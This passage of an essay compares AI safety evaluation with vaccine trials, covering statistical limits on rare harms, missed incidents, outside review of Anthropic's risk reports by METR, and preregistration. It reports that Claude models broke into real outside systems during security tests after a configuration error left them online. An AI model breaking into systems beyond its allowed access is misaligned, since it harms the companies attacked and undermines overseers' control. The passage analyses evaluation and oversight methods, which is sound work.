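To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one task in 100,000, researchers need about 300,000 clean runs. If the model handles ten million tasks a day, that limit still allows up to 100 harms a day. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. If 1,000 clean runs are spread over 25 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to only about 114 independent runs. The upper limit on the harm rate is then roughly 2.6% instead of 0.3%.

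Graders can also miss harmful incidents. If they detect a share *s* of all incidents, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*ns*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a real example, in which Claude models broke into outside companies' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

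Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the company discovered a fourth incident in August while gathering material for an outside reviewer. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

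The wider search is reassuring, but less than its size suggests. It detected all four known incidents, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still detect all four 5% of the time. The upper limit on undetected incidents should therefore be about twice what the rule of three gives. This assumes the four incidents are typical, although all of them came from tests built by the same partner. Most of the 481 million runs probably gave the model no opportunity to break in, so four in 481 million probably understates how often a connected model would do so when it could.

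The rule of three covers only events that the graders know to count, in situations like the ones tested. A million simulated tasks without a break-in are weak evidence of what a model will do when the simulation is accidentally connected to the internet. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure. If five types of failure each appeared exactly once in 10,000 runs, that chance is about 5 in 10,000. But the estimate applies only to further runs of the same kind and to failures that the graders would recognise.

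Vaccine trials were also too small to detect very rare side effects, so regulators kept looking for them after authorisation. AI developers can likewise monitor real use, releasing a model to a small group first and keeping the ability to withdraw it. Before release, they can pay people to search for failures. This is a better way to discover unknown types of failure than another million ordinary runs, although it doesn't estimate how common a failure is.

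### Who checks the developer?

Two groups outside Pfizer could stop it from declaring success too easily. A monitoring committee saw the results for each arm of the trial, and the FDA had published its 50% and 30% standard four weeks before the main phase began. Frontier AI developers largely write their own standards and can change them, which Pfizer could not do with the FDA's. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists changes to two of the company's capability thresholds since its previous report, one for automating AI research and one for developing biological and chemical weapons. These changes did not necessarily weaken the thresholds.

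The same report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. Three researchers at METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

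The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas a vaccine trial's committee sees results as they come in. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions, but readers have to trust that Anthropic would have treated a harsher review the same way.

METR later got much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. In a companion review of the risk report's section on automated research, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought those models might already have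 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Drug companies also keep trade secrets, but the FDA sees the full data and can refuse authorisation, so the public doesn't have to judge the evidence alone. METR can only publish its findings, so each redaction leaves the public with less evidence to judge.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside.

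The point about authority is the more serious one. Sponsors usually pay the members of their monitoring committees, so those members are not wholly independent either, but their advice informs a regulator's decision. Jurkovic and colleagues also published criticism that Anthropic could have blocked, which is evidence against the idea that METR's reviews are worthless.

A developer could make some improvements without a new law. It could let an outside group set the threshold before testing begins, give up its veto, and let a third party decide on redactions. It could also commit to publishing every result. Gray Swan already does this for its public benchmarks, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable figure. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds these tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also pay it to test their models privately.

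### Would fixed plans slow research down?

Much AI safety research explores behaviour that nobody has described yet. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching old transcripts, and it could not have fixed an endpoint in advance for a failure it didn't know about. A researcher who notices something odd in one run may want to change the prompt ten times that afternoon. If she had to write a plan and wait for a committee before each change, she would learn less, and the model might be obsolete before she finished. Exploratory work also needs less precision. Arviv and colleagues point out that a coarse estimate from a small amount of data may be enough for debugging a model, while choosing between two close contenders takes far more.

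This is a good argument against planning every experiment like a phase 3 trial, but vaccine developers didn't plan every experiment that way either. Pfizer explored freely in phase 1 and needed fixed boundaries only for the test of efficacy.

An AI team can explore just as freely and then run one confirmatory experiment. If it tests 20 versions of a training method at a 2.5% error rate each, and none is better than the null value, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Retesting the best one on new tasks, as described earlier, reduces the chance of a false success to 2.5%. The full 23,400 episodes cost about $1,200 at five cents each. Preregistration doesn't have to be slow either. Vaid preregistered 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents.

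A fixed plan is most useful when a result will support a decision, such as whether to release a model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on an internal survey about how people used them. In its review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, some of it from tests METR ran after the model's release. Anthropic could have specified the sample size and how to treat missing answers in a one-page analysis plan before sending out the survey.
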